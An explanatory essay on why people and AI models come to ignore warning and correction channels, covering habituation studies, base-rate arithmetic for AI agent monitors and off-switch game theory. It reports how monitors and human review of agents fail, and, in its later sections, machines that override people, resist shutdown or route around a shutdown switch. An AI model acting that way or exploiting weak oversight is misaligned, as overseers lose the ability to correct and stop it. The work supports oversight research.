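# When people and AI models ignore a whole channel of warnings or corrections

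## How people and models come to ignore a whole channel

People who oversee AI systems rely on messages to know when to step in, and AI models rely on them to recognize their own mistakes. A *signal channel* is a recurring route by which one kind of message reaches a *receiver*, the person or model responsible for acting on it. Each message is a signal, which either contains information worth acting on or is noise. When most of the signals in a channel are noise, the receiver may start to ignore all of them, including the informative ones, which is called *channel-wide neglect*.

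Phone notifications are an everyday example. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of 40,191 Android users who received an average of 26 notifications a day. Suppose a bank's app sends twenty loan offers for every fraud alert, all in the same grey box with the same sound. The app's notifications are the channel, the phone's owner is the receiver and the offers are noise. An owner who has learned to swipe away the offers unread may well swipe away the fraud alert too.

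AI oversight has several such channels. Companies use automated monitors to check the work of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and using tools. When a monitor flags a suspicious session, a human reviewer is supposed to look at it. This handoff from an automated check to a person is called *escalation*.

A *permission prompt* asks a person to approve a single action before an agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated check would replace most of the prompts.

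When a user writes that an answer is wrong, the model is the receiver and has to decide whether to change the answer. Some users are right, while others are mistaken or are testing whether the model will give in.

Noise includes false alarms and other non-actionable alarms. A *false alarm* is a signal raised when the condition it reports is absent, as when a monitor reports that an agent deleted production data but no deletion took place. A *non-actionable alarm* is any signal that calls for no action, which includes false alarms but also true reports of harmless events, such as an agent overwriting a scratch file. The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the condition is present, such as the share of agent sessions that contain real harm. The *positive predictive value* is the share of the channel's signals that are true. It can be very low even for an accurate monitor if the base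 rate is low. A channel with a high positive predictive value can still consist mostly of noise if most of its true reports are trivial.

A low response rate does not prove neglect, because if nearly all commands are safe, a careful reviewer would also approve roughly 97% of them. Anthropic therefore used a *planted signal*, a known test case inserted into a channel to see whether the receiver responds. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was detectable. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

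The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real developer, so the figures may overstate the neglect. These lower stakes do not explain the drop over the session as easily. However, testers who clicked quickly would reach fifty prompts sooner, and Anthropic does not report whether the testers who got that far were otherwise like the rest.

### Habituation and its criteria

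The usual explanation for such a decline is *habituation*, a fall in response to a repeated stimulus that is not due to tired senses or muscles. Psychologists drew up lists of its characteristics in 1966 and 1970. A group of researchers met in 2007 to revise them, and Rankin, Abrams and colleagues (2009), in *Habituation revisited*, published the result, which is now the standard description. It has ten items, which Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, quote one by one. Four of them do most of the work in telling habituation from other things:

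- The response declines with repetition until it levels off, often exponentially.
- It recovers at least partly if the stimulus stays away for a while. This is spontaneous recovery.
- The decline is to some degree specific to the stimulus, so a sufficiently different stimulus still gets a response.
- After a different stimulus has intervened, the response to the *original* stimulus returns. This is dishabituation, and it is easy to confuse with the plain fact that people notice something new.

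Some of the remaining items should worry anyone who runs a channel. After several rounds of repetition and recovery, the response declines faster or further. Repetition can also keep having effects after the response has stopped falling, for example by delaying later recovery, so further noise may still do harm at that point.

Researchers disagree about the mechanism of habituation. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues favour a model by the psychologist Allan Wagner, in which many elements make up the mental representation of a stimulus. A strong stimulus moves 80% of the inactive elements into an active state, which drives the response. At each later moment, 10% of the active elements enter a refractory state, and only 2% of the refractory elements become inactive again. If the same stimulus returns 32 moments later, so few elements are available that the response peaks at about half its first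 height. In this model, longer-lasting habituation occurs because the place where a stimulus keeps appearing becomes associated with it, and the place alone then puts elements into the refractory state before the stimulus arrives.

Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, starts from what habituation is good for. An organism has to judge from noisy sensations whether something dangerous lies behind them, and every needless defensive response costs it feeding time. In his model the strength of the response equals the probability that the true intensity exceeds a danger threshold:

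response = Φ((estimate − threshold) / uncertainty)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a weak stimulus is repeated, the estimate stays below the threshold while the uncertainty shrinks, so the fraction becomes more negative and the response fades towards zero. If the stimulus is strong enough to put the estimate above the threshold, the same shrinking makes the response grow.

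On this account, there is nothing wrong with learning to ignore noise. A phone owner who stops reading loan offers has filtered them correctly. The habit becomes a problem when a fraud alert arrives through the same channel and the owner ignores that too.

### From one stimulus to a whole channel

People come to ignore a whole channel through *generalization*, in which their lowered response to the bad signals carries over to the good ones. If habituation were strictly specific, they would tune out the offers and still respond to the fraud alert. In Gershman's model, what an organism learns about one stimulus transfers to another according to how similar they are to the senses, and the transfer falls off exponentially with the distance between them. The importance of the new signal does not affect the transfer.

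Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested for this step with 600 people recruited online. Participants sorted images of Batman into drawings and photographs, with ten seconds for each. After each image, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. A fake browser security warning replaced the score box after the first image for half the participants, and after the fifteenth for the other half, who had by then dismissed fourteen score boxes.

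Two of the four warnings, a request for the user's location and a request to install a browser extension, looked much like the score box. The fitted odds imply that about 25% of people clicked through the location request when it came first and about 46% when it came fifteenth. For the extension request, click-through rose from about 25% to 39%. Click-through did not change significantly for the other two warnings, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros, which looked quite different from the score box. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. They reacted no faster to it when it came fifteenth than when it came first, which is evidence against tiredness or haste as the explanation for the rises.

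The evidence is good but not conclusive. The result for the extension request is significant only on a one-sided test. Hardly anyone clicked through the program warning even when it came first, so the warnings differed in how alarming they were as well as in how they looked. Vance and colleagues also report that reactions to the program warning sped up (p = 0.021) but treat this as no difference. They acknowledge that people may have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

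In an experiment on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, *Trained to accept* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) concluded that people had grown used to having to accept software licence agreements, and so blindly accepted other consent dialogs. A later journal article, also titled *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports three more experiments, two of them in the field, in which habituation spread from notifications to warnings. It spread less when the two looked different or required different responses. The article adds that habituation may spread even in people who can consciously tell a warning from a notification. If so, training staff to recognise the important signals will not be enough.

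In a real channel, good and bad signals often look identical apart from their text. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with a similar situation. For three weeks, 102 students installed apps from a store that the researchers had built, and saw about five permission warnings per weekday. They were told to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos. About 37% of the warnings listed one of these permissions, so this channel was far less noisy than most. Correct rejections still fell from 87% to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. The rate partly recovered after a day or more without warnings, though the statistical evidence for this is weak.

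Context may be another way that habituation to a single stimulus spreads to a whole channel. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be tied to the context where it occurred, which fits the role of surroundings in Wagner's model. A review console or an approval window is such a context, which would explain why a reviewer stops responding to signals on one screen but stays alert at another. Context alone does not explain why the reviewer would ignore a new signal on the old screen, so similarity between signals must still be part of the explanation.

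### Other causes of silence

*Alarm fatigue* means slower or missing responses among people exposed to many alarms, whatever the cause. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the similar term "approval fatigue". Both terms describe a symptom, which may have nothing to do with tiredness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews much of the research on why people oversee agents badly, including work on approval fatigue, overload, complacency, falling vigilance and misplaced trust. It does not try to measure how much each contributes. Five causes other than habituation should be discussed separately because they call for different remedies.

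*Justified discounting* means that a receiver ignores a signal after correctly judging that it is not worth checking. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some time switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These are deliberate acts, so they look more like discounting than inattention, though the users may not have judged correctly. On Gershman's account, habituation is itself a kind of discounting, so the two are hard to separate. In practice, they differ in what restores the response. A discounting receiver responds to evidence that the channel has improved, which a rest or a new colour scheme does not provide.

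In *overload*, the receiver would act on the signals but lacks the time. Mitchell and colleagues stress that agents produce plans, commands and reasoning faster than a person can read them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of systems with many agents. An overloaded reviewer starts acting on the signals again as soon as the load lightens, even if the channel is as noisy as before.

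*Declining vigilance* is nearly the reverse problem. Attention drops during a long watch in which little happens, and the receiver misses a signal without having decided to dismiss it. Removing noise could make this worse, because even less would happen during the watch. Shortening shifts should help more than lightening the workload.

*Learned irrelevance* occurs when a receiver learns that a signal predicts nothing and keeps believing this after it stops being true. Discounting the signal may be justified at first. But a reviewer who no longer opens the flags cannot find out that they have improved, and so starts responding to them again slowly or not at all. The students in the app-store experiment may have learned something similar, since the apps were safe and no harm followed when they broke the rule.

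*Over-trust* leads people to ignore a channel because they trust the system it monitors too much. A developer who believes an agent is reliable will dismiss even a clear warning about it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. A developer who over-trusts an agent may also take fewer warnings from the monitor as further proof that the agent is working well. They would probably respond differently after seeing the agent make an obvious mistake, and they might heed the same warning about an agent they trusted less.

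The table shows what to expect under each cause if one thing changes and everything else stays the same. "Noise stops" means only informative signals still arrive, and "workload falls" means the receiver has less other work.

| Cause | Noise stops | Workload falls | Signal changes its look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Response partly returns with time alone | Little change | Response returns at once, then fades again if the noise goes on |
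| Justified discounting | Response returns once the receiver knows the channel has improved | Some rise, because checking costs less | No change, unless the new look says something about reliability |
| Overload | Response rises at once | Response rises at once | Little change, unless the new look helps with sorting |
| Declining vigilance | No gain, perhaps a loss | Little gain without breaks or shorter shifts | Brief rise if the signal is easier to notice |
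| Learned irrelevance | Slow return, because the receiver has stopped checking | Little change | Response returns if the receiver takes it for a new signal |
| Over-trust | Little change, perhaps a loss | Little change | Little change |

Most of these predictions follow from the definitions and still need testing. The app-store experiment directly supports only the predictions for habituation after a rest and after a change in the signal's appearance. A change in appearance cannot distinguish habituation from learned irrelevance, because the response should return in either case. A rest distinguishes them better, because time alone should not undo a belief that the signal is worthless.

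In Anthropic's usage data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval and 3% of the permission prompts. People who trusted the agent blindly would probably not reject so many plans, so over-trust is unlikely to fully explain why they reject so few prompts. But plans also invite differences of taste that routine commands don't, so the two rates are a poor measure of how much attention users pay.

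### When the receiver is a model

A language model does not tire as people do, so "ignoring" needs a separate definition for models. A model ignores a channel if its output stays the same whether or not the channel supplies valid information. A model that rejects a wrong correction is not ignoring the channel if a right one would have changed its answer. *In-context updating* means revising an answer in light of information supplied during the interaction, and neglect means failing to do so when the information warrants it.

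Training can teach a model to ignore corrections. The fault is then stored in the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts to make rewarded outputs more likely, so it is present at the start of every new conversation. Suppose developers want to reduce a model's *sycophancy*, its deference to a user's claim beyond what the evidence warrants. They train it on conversations in which users object to correct answers, and they reward it for standing firm. A model that checks each objection and finds it wrong earns full reward, but so does a model that rejects every objection without checking. Unless the training also includes valid corrections, the rewards don't favour checking over stubbornness, and the developers may end up with *over-correction*, the rejection of valid corrections by a model trained to resist invalid ones.

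A model can also come to ignore a channel within one conversation, without any change to its weights. Its next output depends on all the text before it, including the record of how earlier signals turned out. In Claude Code, a probe checks web pages, files and tool outputs for hidden instructions that try to hijack the model, and the software adds a warning to Claude's context when the probe detects something suspicious. If twenty such warnings in a long session had been about harmless pages, a model might discount the twenty-first. That could be justified, or the model could be dismissing all such warnings, even one with obvious evidence behind it. Starting a new conversation removes the twenty warnings and their effect, unless the agent carries notes over.

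"Habituation" is an analogy when applied to AI models, whether they come to ignore a channel through training or within a conversation. The term does not require a brain, since, as Gershman points out, the plant *Mimosa* and the single-celled *Stentor* habituate. But it does require a pattern of behaviour that includes spontaneous recovery, the return of a response after a break from the stimulus. A model's weights do not revert with time, and an hour's silence in a conversation does not change the text the model reads next, except perhaps for a timestamp. Specificity carries over better, since an experimenter can reword a correction or deliver it through a tool and see whether the model still ignores it.

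People and models can also affect each other. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which training reinforces degraded oversight. If the feedback includes approvals that people clicked through without reading, a model can learn to repeat actions that nobody judged to be safe.

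## Calculating what a channel's signals are worth

A receiver who ignores a channel may be making the right decision. If checking the signals takes more time or money than the prevented losses are worth, the neglect is justified discounting, and urging the receiver to check them would waste more time. Judging this requires knowing how often the signals are true, how much time or money a check takes, and how much loss it prevents.

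### How many flags are true

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the positive predictive value of a monitor's flags:

positive predictive value = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags.

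Suppose AI agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the safe ones. It raises 90 true flags and 4,995 false ones, so its positive predictive value is 90 / 5,085, or about 1.8%.

The monitor provides information, since a flagged action is about 18 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. But safe actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so a flagged action is still unlikely to be dangerous. Better detection would hardly help, since a monitor that caught all 100 dangerous actions would still have a positive predictive value of only 2.0%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would help more, leaving about 590 flags, about 15% of them true.

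Published false positive rates are easy to misread because the term has two meanings. More often, it means the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI systems that review scientific papers, uses it for the share of a system's flags that a panel judged clearly false. The monitor in the example has a false positive rate of 5% by the first definition and 98% by the second.

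Computer security teams faced the base-rate problem long before AI agents existed. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' rule to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson's example is a small network that each day writes a million log records and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000. Even if the software catches every intrusion, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a positive predictive value of only 66%. At 1 in 1,000, the value falls to about 2%. Axelsson also looked at published tests of real detectors. A few came close to a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but several had rates ten to a thousand times higher.

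Tests of agent monitors can hide this problem because dangerous actions are far more common in them than in ordinary use. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could catch tool calls that leak information. The probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%) and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak. These rates are close to those in the worked example, yet 24% of the probe's flags were correct. If one call in 1,000 were a leak, only about 1.5% of the flags would be correct at the same rates.

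*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that benchmarks set the base rate "far above any deployment base rate", so their precision (positive predictive value) reveals little about a monitor in use. An operator should instead combine the detection and false alarm rates from the test with an estimate of the base rate in deployment. This still assumes that the safe actions in the test resemble those in deployment.

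Some deployed monitors have much lower false alarm rates than 5%. According to besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, the classifier that replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real requests in Anthropic's tests. It missed 17% of 52 actions that overstepped the agent's task. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 17% of its flags would be correct, though 52 cases are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. The trade publication SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of sessions in five months, so the false alarm rate at that severity must be below 1 in 10,000. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system.

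An operator can usually lower the false alarm rate by requiring a higher score before the monitor raises a flag, but this also lowers the detection rate. At a stricter threshold, the probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents* flagged 0.1% of calls in refusing episodes but caught only 21% of the leaks. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that the positive predictive value can level off as the threshold rises, because the monitor starts to lose true cases along with false ones. The false alarm rate may also have a floor. If 1% of safe actions receive the highest possible score, no threshold can bring the rate down to 0.5% without silencing the monitor altogether.

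### When a check pays

Suppose a check costs *c*, and checking a true flag averts a loss of *L*. If *p* is the positive predictive value, the average check averts *p* × *L*. Checking therefore pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *L*

If a check takes 5 minutes and a true flag, once checked, saves 200 minutes of repair work, checking saves time overall only if more than 5 / 200, or 2.5%, of flags are true. Only 1.8% of the monitor's flags are true. Checking all 5,085 would take 25,425 minutes and save 18,000 minutes of repair work, so a reviewer who has to check either every flag or none is right to ignore the channel. The table shows what happens if only the false alarm rate changes.

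| False alarm rate | Flags | Share true | Minutes to check all | Minutes averted | Net minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,085 | 1.8% | 25,425 | 18,000 | −7,425 |
| 3.5% | about 3,590 | 2.5% | about 17,930 | 18,000 | about 70 |
| 2% | 2,088 | 4.3% | 10,440 | 18,000 | 7,560 |
| 0.5% | about 590 | 15% | about 2,950 | 18,000 | about 15,050 |

Whether the 5% channel is worth checking depends heavily on *L*, an average over all the true cases. Suppose that 89 of the 90 true flags would save 200 minutes each, and the last would prevent the loss of a production database that takes 20,000 minutes to rebuild. The average rises to 420 minutes and the threshold drops to 1.2%, so the reviewer should check every flag. Rare large losses are the hardest to estimate, so an operator should be slow to conclude from a handful of ordinary cases that a channel is worthless.

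The formula also assumes that a check always reveals the danger. A reviewer who recognises only half of the true cases averts half as much harm, which doubles the threshold to 5%.

The burden a flag imposes depends on what happens next. If a flag only sends one action to a reviewer, it takes up the reviewer's time. If it stops the agent, work is lost too, and the number that matters is how many sessions contain at least one flag. *Pre-Crime for Agents* estimates that about 69% of sessions would contain a flag if the probe flagged each call independently at a 5% rate. The actual figure was 59%, because flags clustered in the same sessions. So a false alarm rate that looks tolerable per action can interrupt most of an agent's sessions.

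People may stop responding to a channel well before checking it stops being worthwhile. Axelsson believed that if the positive predictive value was low, a security officer would quickly learn to ignore all alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate every one. No one had tested this on intrusion detection, so Axelsson relied on research from settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. In Axelsson's network, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms and two true ones a day. At 5 minutes a check, the officer would spend 510 minutes a day, which is worthwhile if catching each intrusion saves more than 255 minutes. Most successful break-ins would lose far more time than that. If Axelsson was right about people, many officers would ignore these alarms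 even though they were well worth checking.

### Sorting the flags

Ignoring the whole channel is a mistake if the receiver can tell some flags from others before checking them. Suppose 200 of the 5,085 flags are of a recognizable type, such as attempts to delete files outside the project folder, and these 200 include 60 of the 90 true cases, so their positive predictive value is 30%. Checking only these flags takes 1,000 minutes and prevents the loss of 12,000.

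The other 4,885 flags include 30 true cases, or 0.6%. Checking them would take 24,425 minutes and avert a loss of only 6,000, so the reviewer should still ignore them. The 1.8% average describes neither group well, and a reviewer who acts on it gives up a net saving of 11,000 minutes. Ignoring the 4,885 flags does allow some harm, because 30 flagged dangerous actions go unchecked, in addition to the ten that the monitor missed.

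Real channels do contain groups this different. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the panel judged 67% of the leading systems' mathematics flags on machine-learning papers to be false. The figure was 30% on astrophysics papers, and only 3% for flags about general issues. An author who checked a few mathematics flags and found most of them wrong might stop reading the reviews and miss the general comments, which are almost always sound. The mathematics flags may be worth checking too, since missing an error in a proof can do far more harm than spending time dismissing two false flags.

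The same tests show why the average is a poor guide to whether a channel has improved. A more structured prompt cut GPT-5.5's false flags on machine-learning papers from 12 to 9 and its total flags from 131 to 69. Authors had fewer false flags to read, but the share of flags that were false rose from 9% to 13%. The share rose because the prompt roughly halved the number of general flags, which are rarely wrong, and not because the quality of any type of flag changed.

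A receiver may also be able to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. Waiting makes sense if later signals will distinguish attackers from ordinary users and the attacker cannot do much damage in the meantime.

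### Why a little information can be worth nothing

A flag from the original monitor makes danger 18 times as likely, yet it is worth nothing to a reviewer who cannot sort the flags. In *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove the general rule that information has value only if it can change which choice is best. Before the monitor runs, the chance that an action is dangerous is 0.1%. It rises to 1.8% if the monitor flags the action and falls to about 0.01% if it does not. All three are below the 2.5% threshold, so leaving the action unchecked is always best.

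A channel can improve a great deal without changing how a sensible receiver responds. If the operator had halved the monitor's false alarm rate from 10% to 5%, the positive predictive value would have doubled from 0.9% to 1.8%, and the reviewer would still have been right to ignore the flags. The flags would have been worth checking only if the false alarm rate had fallen below about 3.5%.

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a related result in 1984. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates the theorem and examines its conditions. The theorem concerns a signal whose informativeness can be increased gradually from zero. Under the theorem's conditions, the marginal value of information is zero at the start, so if the information is useful, later amounts must be worth more than the first over some range.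 If information has a price, people will not buy small quantities of it. The same should hold for attention, so a receiver may do best to ignore a weak channel that takes time to follow.

The original theorem has these conditions:

- There are finitely many possible states of the world and finitely many signals.
- The probability of each signal changes smoothly as the dial turns up from zero.
- The receiver's best decision also changes smoothly, and with the dial at zero it is the same whatever signal arrives.

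The smoothness conditions matter because small adjustments near an optimum bring very little benefit. Suppose someone can buy any amount of insurance and already has the right amount for their current beliefs. If news changes their estimate of the risk by a small amount ε, they adjust their cover slightly, and De Lara and Gossner show that the gain is proportional to ε². A change one tenth as large therefore brings one hundredth of the gain. For someone whose estimate is so low that they buy no insurance, small news is worth nothing. But for someone who is exactly undecided about buying insurance, the gain is proportional to ε, so even slight evidence is useful.

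The theorem can also fail when informative signals are rare but strong. Chade and Schlee give an example with a signal that can occur in only one of two states of the world, so it leaves the receiver certain of the state, however rarely it arrives. De Lara and Gossner analyse a similar case, in which the receiver watches briefly for a rare event. Even a very short watch has value if seeing the event would change the receiver's belief enough to change the best action.

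A channel's value depends on how it arranges its information as well as how much it carries. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, holds the amount of information fixed and compares the best and worst ways to arrange it for a particular decision. Information has value from the first unit under the best arrangement, but a small amount is almost always worthless under the worst. The worked example shows a similar contrast. A monitor that raised only the 200 strong flags would catch 60 dangerous actions, compared with the original's 90, but it would save the reviewer 11,000 minutes, while the original's 5,085 unsorted flags save none.

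Checking flags also shows whether the channel has changed, a benefit these calculations leave out. Checking 50 random flags takes 250 minutes. The reviewer should find about one true case if the positive predictive value is still 1.8%, and seven or eight if it has risen to 15%. Without such samples, justified discounting can turn into learned irrelevance, with the reviewer still ignoring the flags after they have become more reliable.

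### When a machine gains by deferring to a person

The same kind of calculation applies when people correct machines. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a machine whose goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is uncertain what that is. The machine is considering an action worth *U* to the person, where *U* may be negative and only the person knows its value. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

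The gain from waiting is the expected value of leaving the decision to the person, minus the value of the machine's best alternative:

gain from deferring = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here E means the average over the machine's beliefs, and π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*. If the person is perfectly rational, they allow the action only when *U* is positive, so the gain is never negative. It is positive whenever the machine thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

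Suppose the machine estimates a 90% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. Acting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9, because the person stops every harmful action and allows every good one. If the person misjudges 20% of good actions and 20% of harmful ones, deferring is worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 5 = 6.2, which is better than acting alone. If the person gets 40% of each wrong, deferring is worth only 3.4, and the machine does better by overriding the person. The break-even error rate is about 36%.

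A more confident machine will tolerate less human error. If it puts the chance of harm at 1%, acting alone seems to be worth 9.4, and deferring pays only if the person is wrong less than about 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a machine whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from deferring = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess)

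The term π′(*U*) measures how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises. Deferring is therefore worthwhile when the machine is uncertain and the person can tell good actions from bad ones. It loses more value when the machine has a strong expectation about the action's value and the person often overrules it. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car should not offer the child an off switch.

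A machine also has no reason to defer to a person who approves everything. In the example, deferring to such a person is worth 9 − 5 = 4, the same as acting at once, and less if asking has any downside. Claude Code's users come close to this pattern, rejecting only 3% of its permission prompts by Anthropic's count, though most of the prompts may well deserve approval.

In the original off-switch game, the person cannot ignore the machine's request. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the game to repeated decisions in which the machine chooses whether to act or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust the machine or oversee it. The off-switch game is the special case in which the person always oversees. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a cost of asking and a cost of overseeing. If the machine asks and the person trusts it without checking,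 asking has a cost and no benefit. If the person checks, asking is worthwhile only if the benefit of the correction exceeds the two costs combined.

That paper also shows how too many requests can make a whole channel useless. In its two-state version, only the machine has information about whether its proposal is risky. If it asks only about risky proposals, the person can infer the risk from the request and stop the action. If it asks about safe proposals too, the person learns nothing from being asked. The person then either lets everything through, so that oversight corrects nothing, or stops everything, including the good proposals. Both outcomes are worse than when the machine asks only about risky proposals. A fully rational person therefore ignores the requests even without habituation or fatigue.

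Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a "noisily rational" person, whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. With their error parameter set to 10, the person allows an action worth −5 about 38% of the time and one worth −50 less than 1% of the time. But most of the paid testers in the coding study described earlier did not refuse a clearly dangerous command. People who have stopped reading make large mistakes as easily as small ones, so a machine that relied on the noisily rational model would overestimate how much protection they provide.

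### Obedience and the machine's estimate of human error

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to a person who gives a series of orders. The machine can follow each order, or it can use the orders so far to infer what the person wants and act on that. An ideal machine with a correct model never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does strictly better unless the person is perfectly rational. Over time, it learns to follow only the orders that serve the person's goals. When the person is less rational, the machine eventually gains more from being able to disobey, but it takes longer to learn because the orders are weaker evidence of what the person wants.

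This calculation can go wrong because the machine may misjudge how often the person errs. In the earlier example, the person gets 20% of decisions wrong, deferring is worth 6.2, and acting alone is worth 4. If the machine estimates the error rate at 40%, it calculates that deferring is worth 3.4 and overrides the person. It then loses 2.2 per decision instead of gaining the 0.6 it calculated. Experience may not correct the estimate. If the machine counts every disagreement as the person's error, each valid correction raises its estimate of how often the person is wrong.

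Milli and colleagues find that the damage from a wrong error rate depends on how the machine learns. Their ideal machine starts with prior beliefs about the person's preferences and updates them with each order. The more error it assumes, the less each order counts against those beliefs, so a wrong error rate can change what it does. A simpler machine picks whichever preferences make the past orders most likely, without using prior beliefs. A wrong error rate changes its estimate of how strong the preferences are, but not how it ranks the actions, so its choices stay the same. In exchange for this protection, it performs somewhat worse when the model is correct.

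Neither method protects the machine if its model leaves out something the person cares about. For example, a coding agent with no concept of readable code would take a user's request to replace a fast function with a clearer one for a mistake. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that machines whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than machines that always obeyed. Machines whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than those that always obeyed.

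They also propose a test for missing features. If the simpler machine's model is right, the machine should nearly always agree with a person's first order. So it can obey for an initial period, ten orders in their simulations, and check how often it would have followed each order, based on its model, if that order had come first. If it would often have disobeyed, that suggests features are missing, and it should keep obeying. This rule did better than trusting the model when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

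Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, takes the objection further with the example of a machine whose model contains a sign error. A risky plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, a safe plan is worth 1, and shutting down is worth 0. In 10% of cases, a programming error makes the machine value the risky plan at 2 or 54 instead. The faulty machine rates the risky plan highest whatever it learns about the person's preferences. No order can change its decision, so it calculates that the information in a shutdown command is worth nothing. In 5% of all cases, the machine is faulty and the plan is harmful, which lowers the person's average result by 2.5 per game. The gains in the other cases are too small to make up for this, so the person loses on average no matter what orders they give.

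Carey's alternative is to program the machine to obey shutdown commands without weighing them. The person can then order the safe plan and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But this works only if the machine cannot avoid the point where the switch takes effect. When Carey gave the faulty machine a way around that point, the machine used it, and the expected loss returned.

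Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their model, which assumes that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about *U*. With another source, the machine might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the machine having no other source, having well-calibrated uncertainty about its goals, and treating the person's interventions as reasonably rational. A language model rewarded in training for rejecting every correction will behave much like a machine that greatly overestimates human error, although it does not explicitly calculate the value of deferring to a user.

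## Measuring whether people still respond

How much protection a person provides depends on how often they stop dangerous actions, and we can learn very little about that from their approval rate. Claude Code's 97% approval rate, for example, could come from either careful or careless users. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A careful user rejects every dangerous command, along with 3% of the safe ones because they would rather do things another way. They approve 96.9% of commands. A careless user who rejects 3% of safe commands but no dangerous ones approves 97.0%.

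Changes in the approval rate are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in March 2026, and by August the share of rejections had fallen by more than half. Users may have become less attentive, or Claude may have proposed fewer commands worth rejecting. A planted signal avoids this ambiguity because whoever plants it knows the right answer in advance.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

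In Anthropic's planted-signal experiment, described earlier, 13.6% of the testers refused the dangerous command, with a sampling error of about ±2 percentage points. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour the research vendor was watching. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts, but these were different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command.

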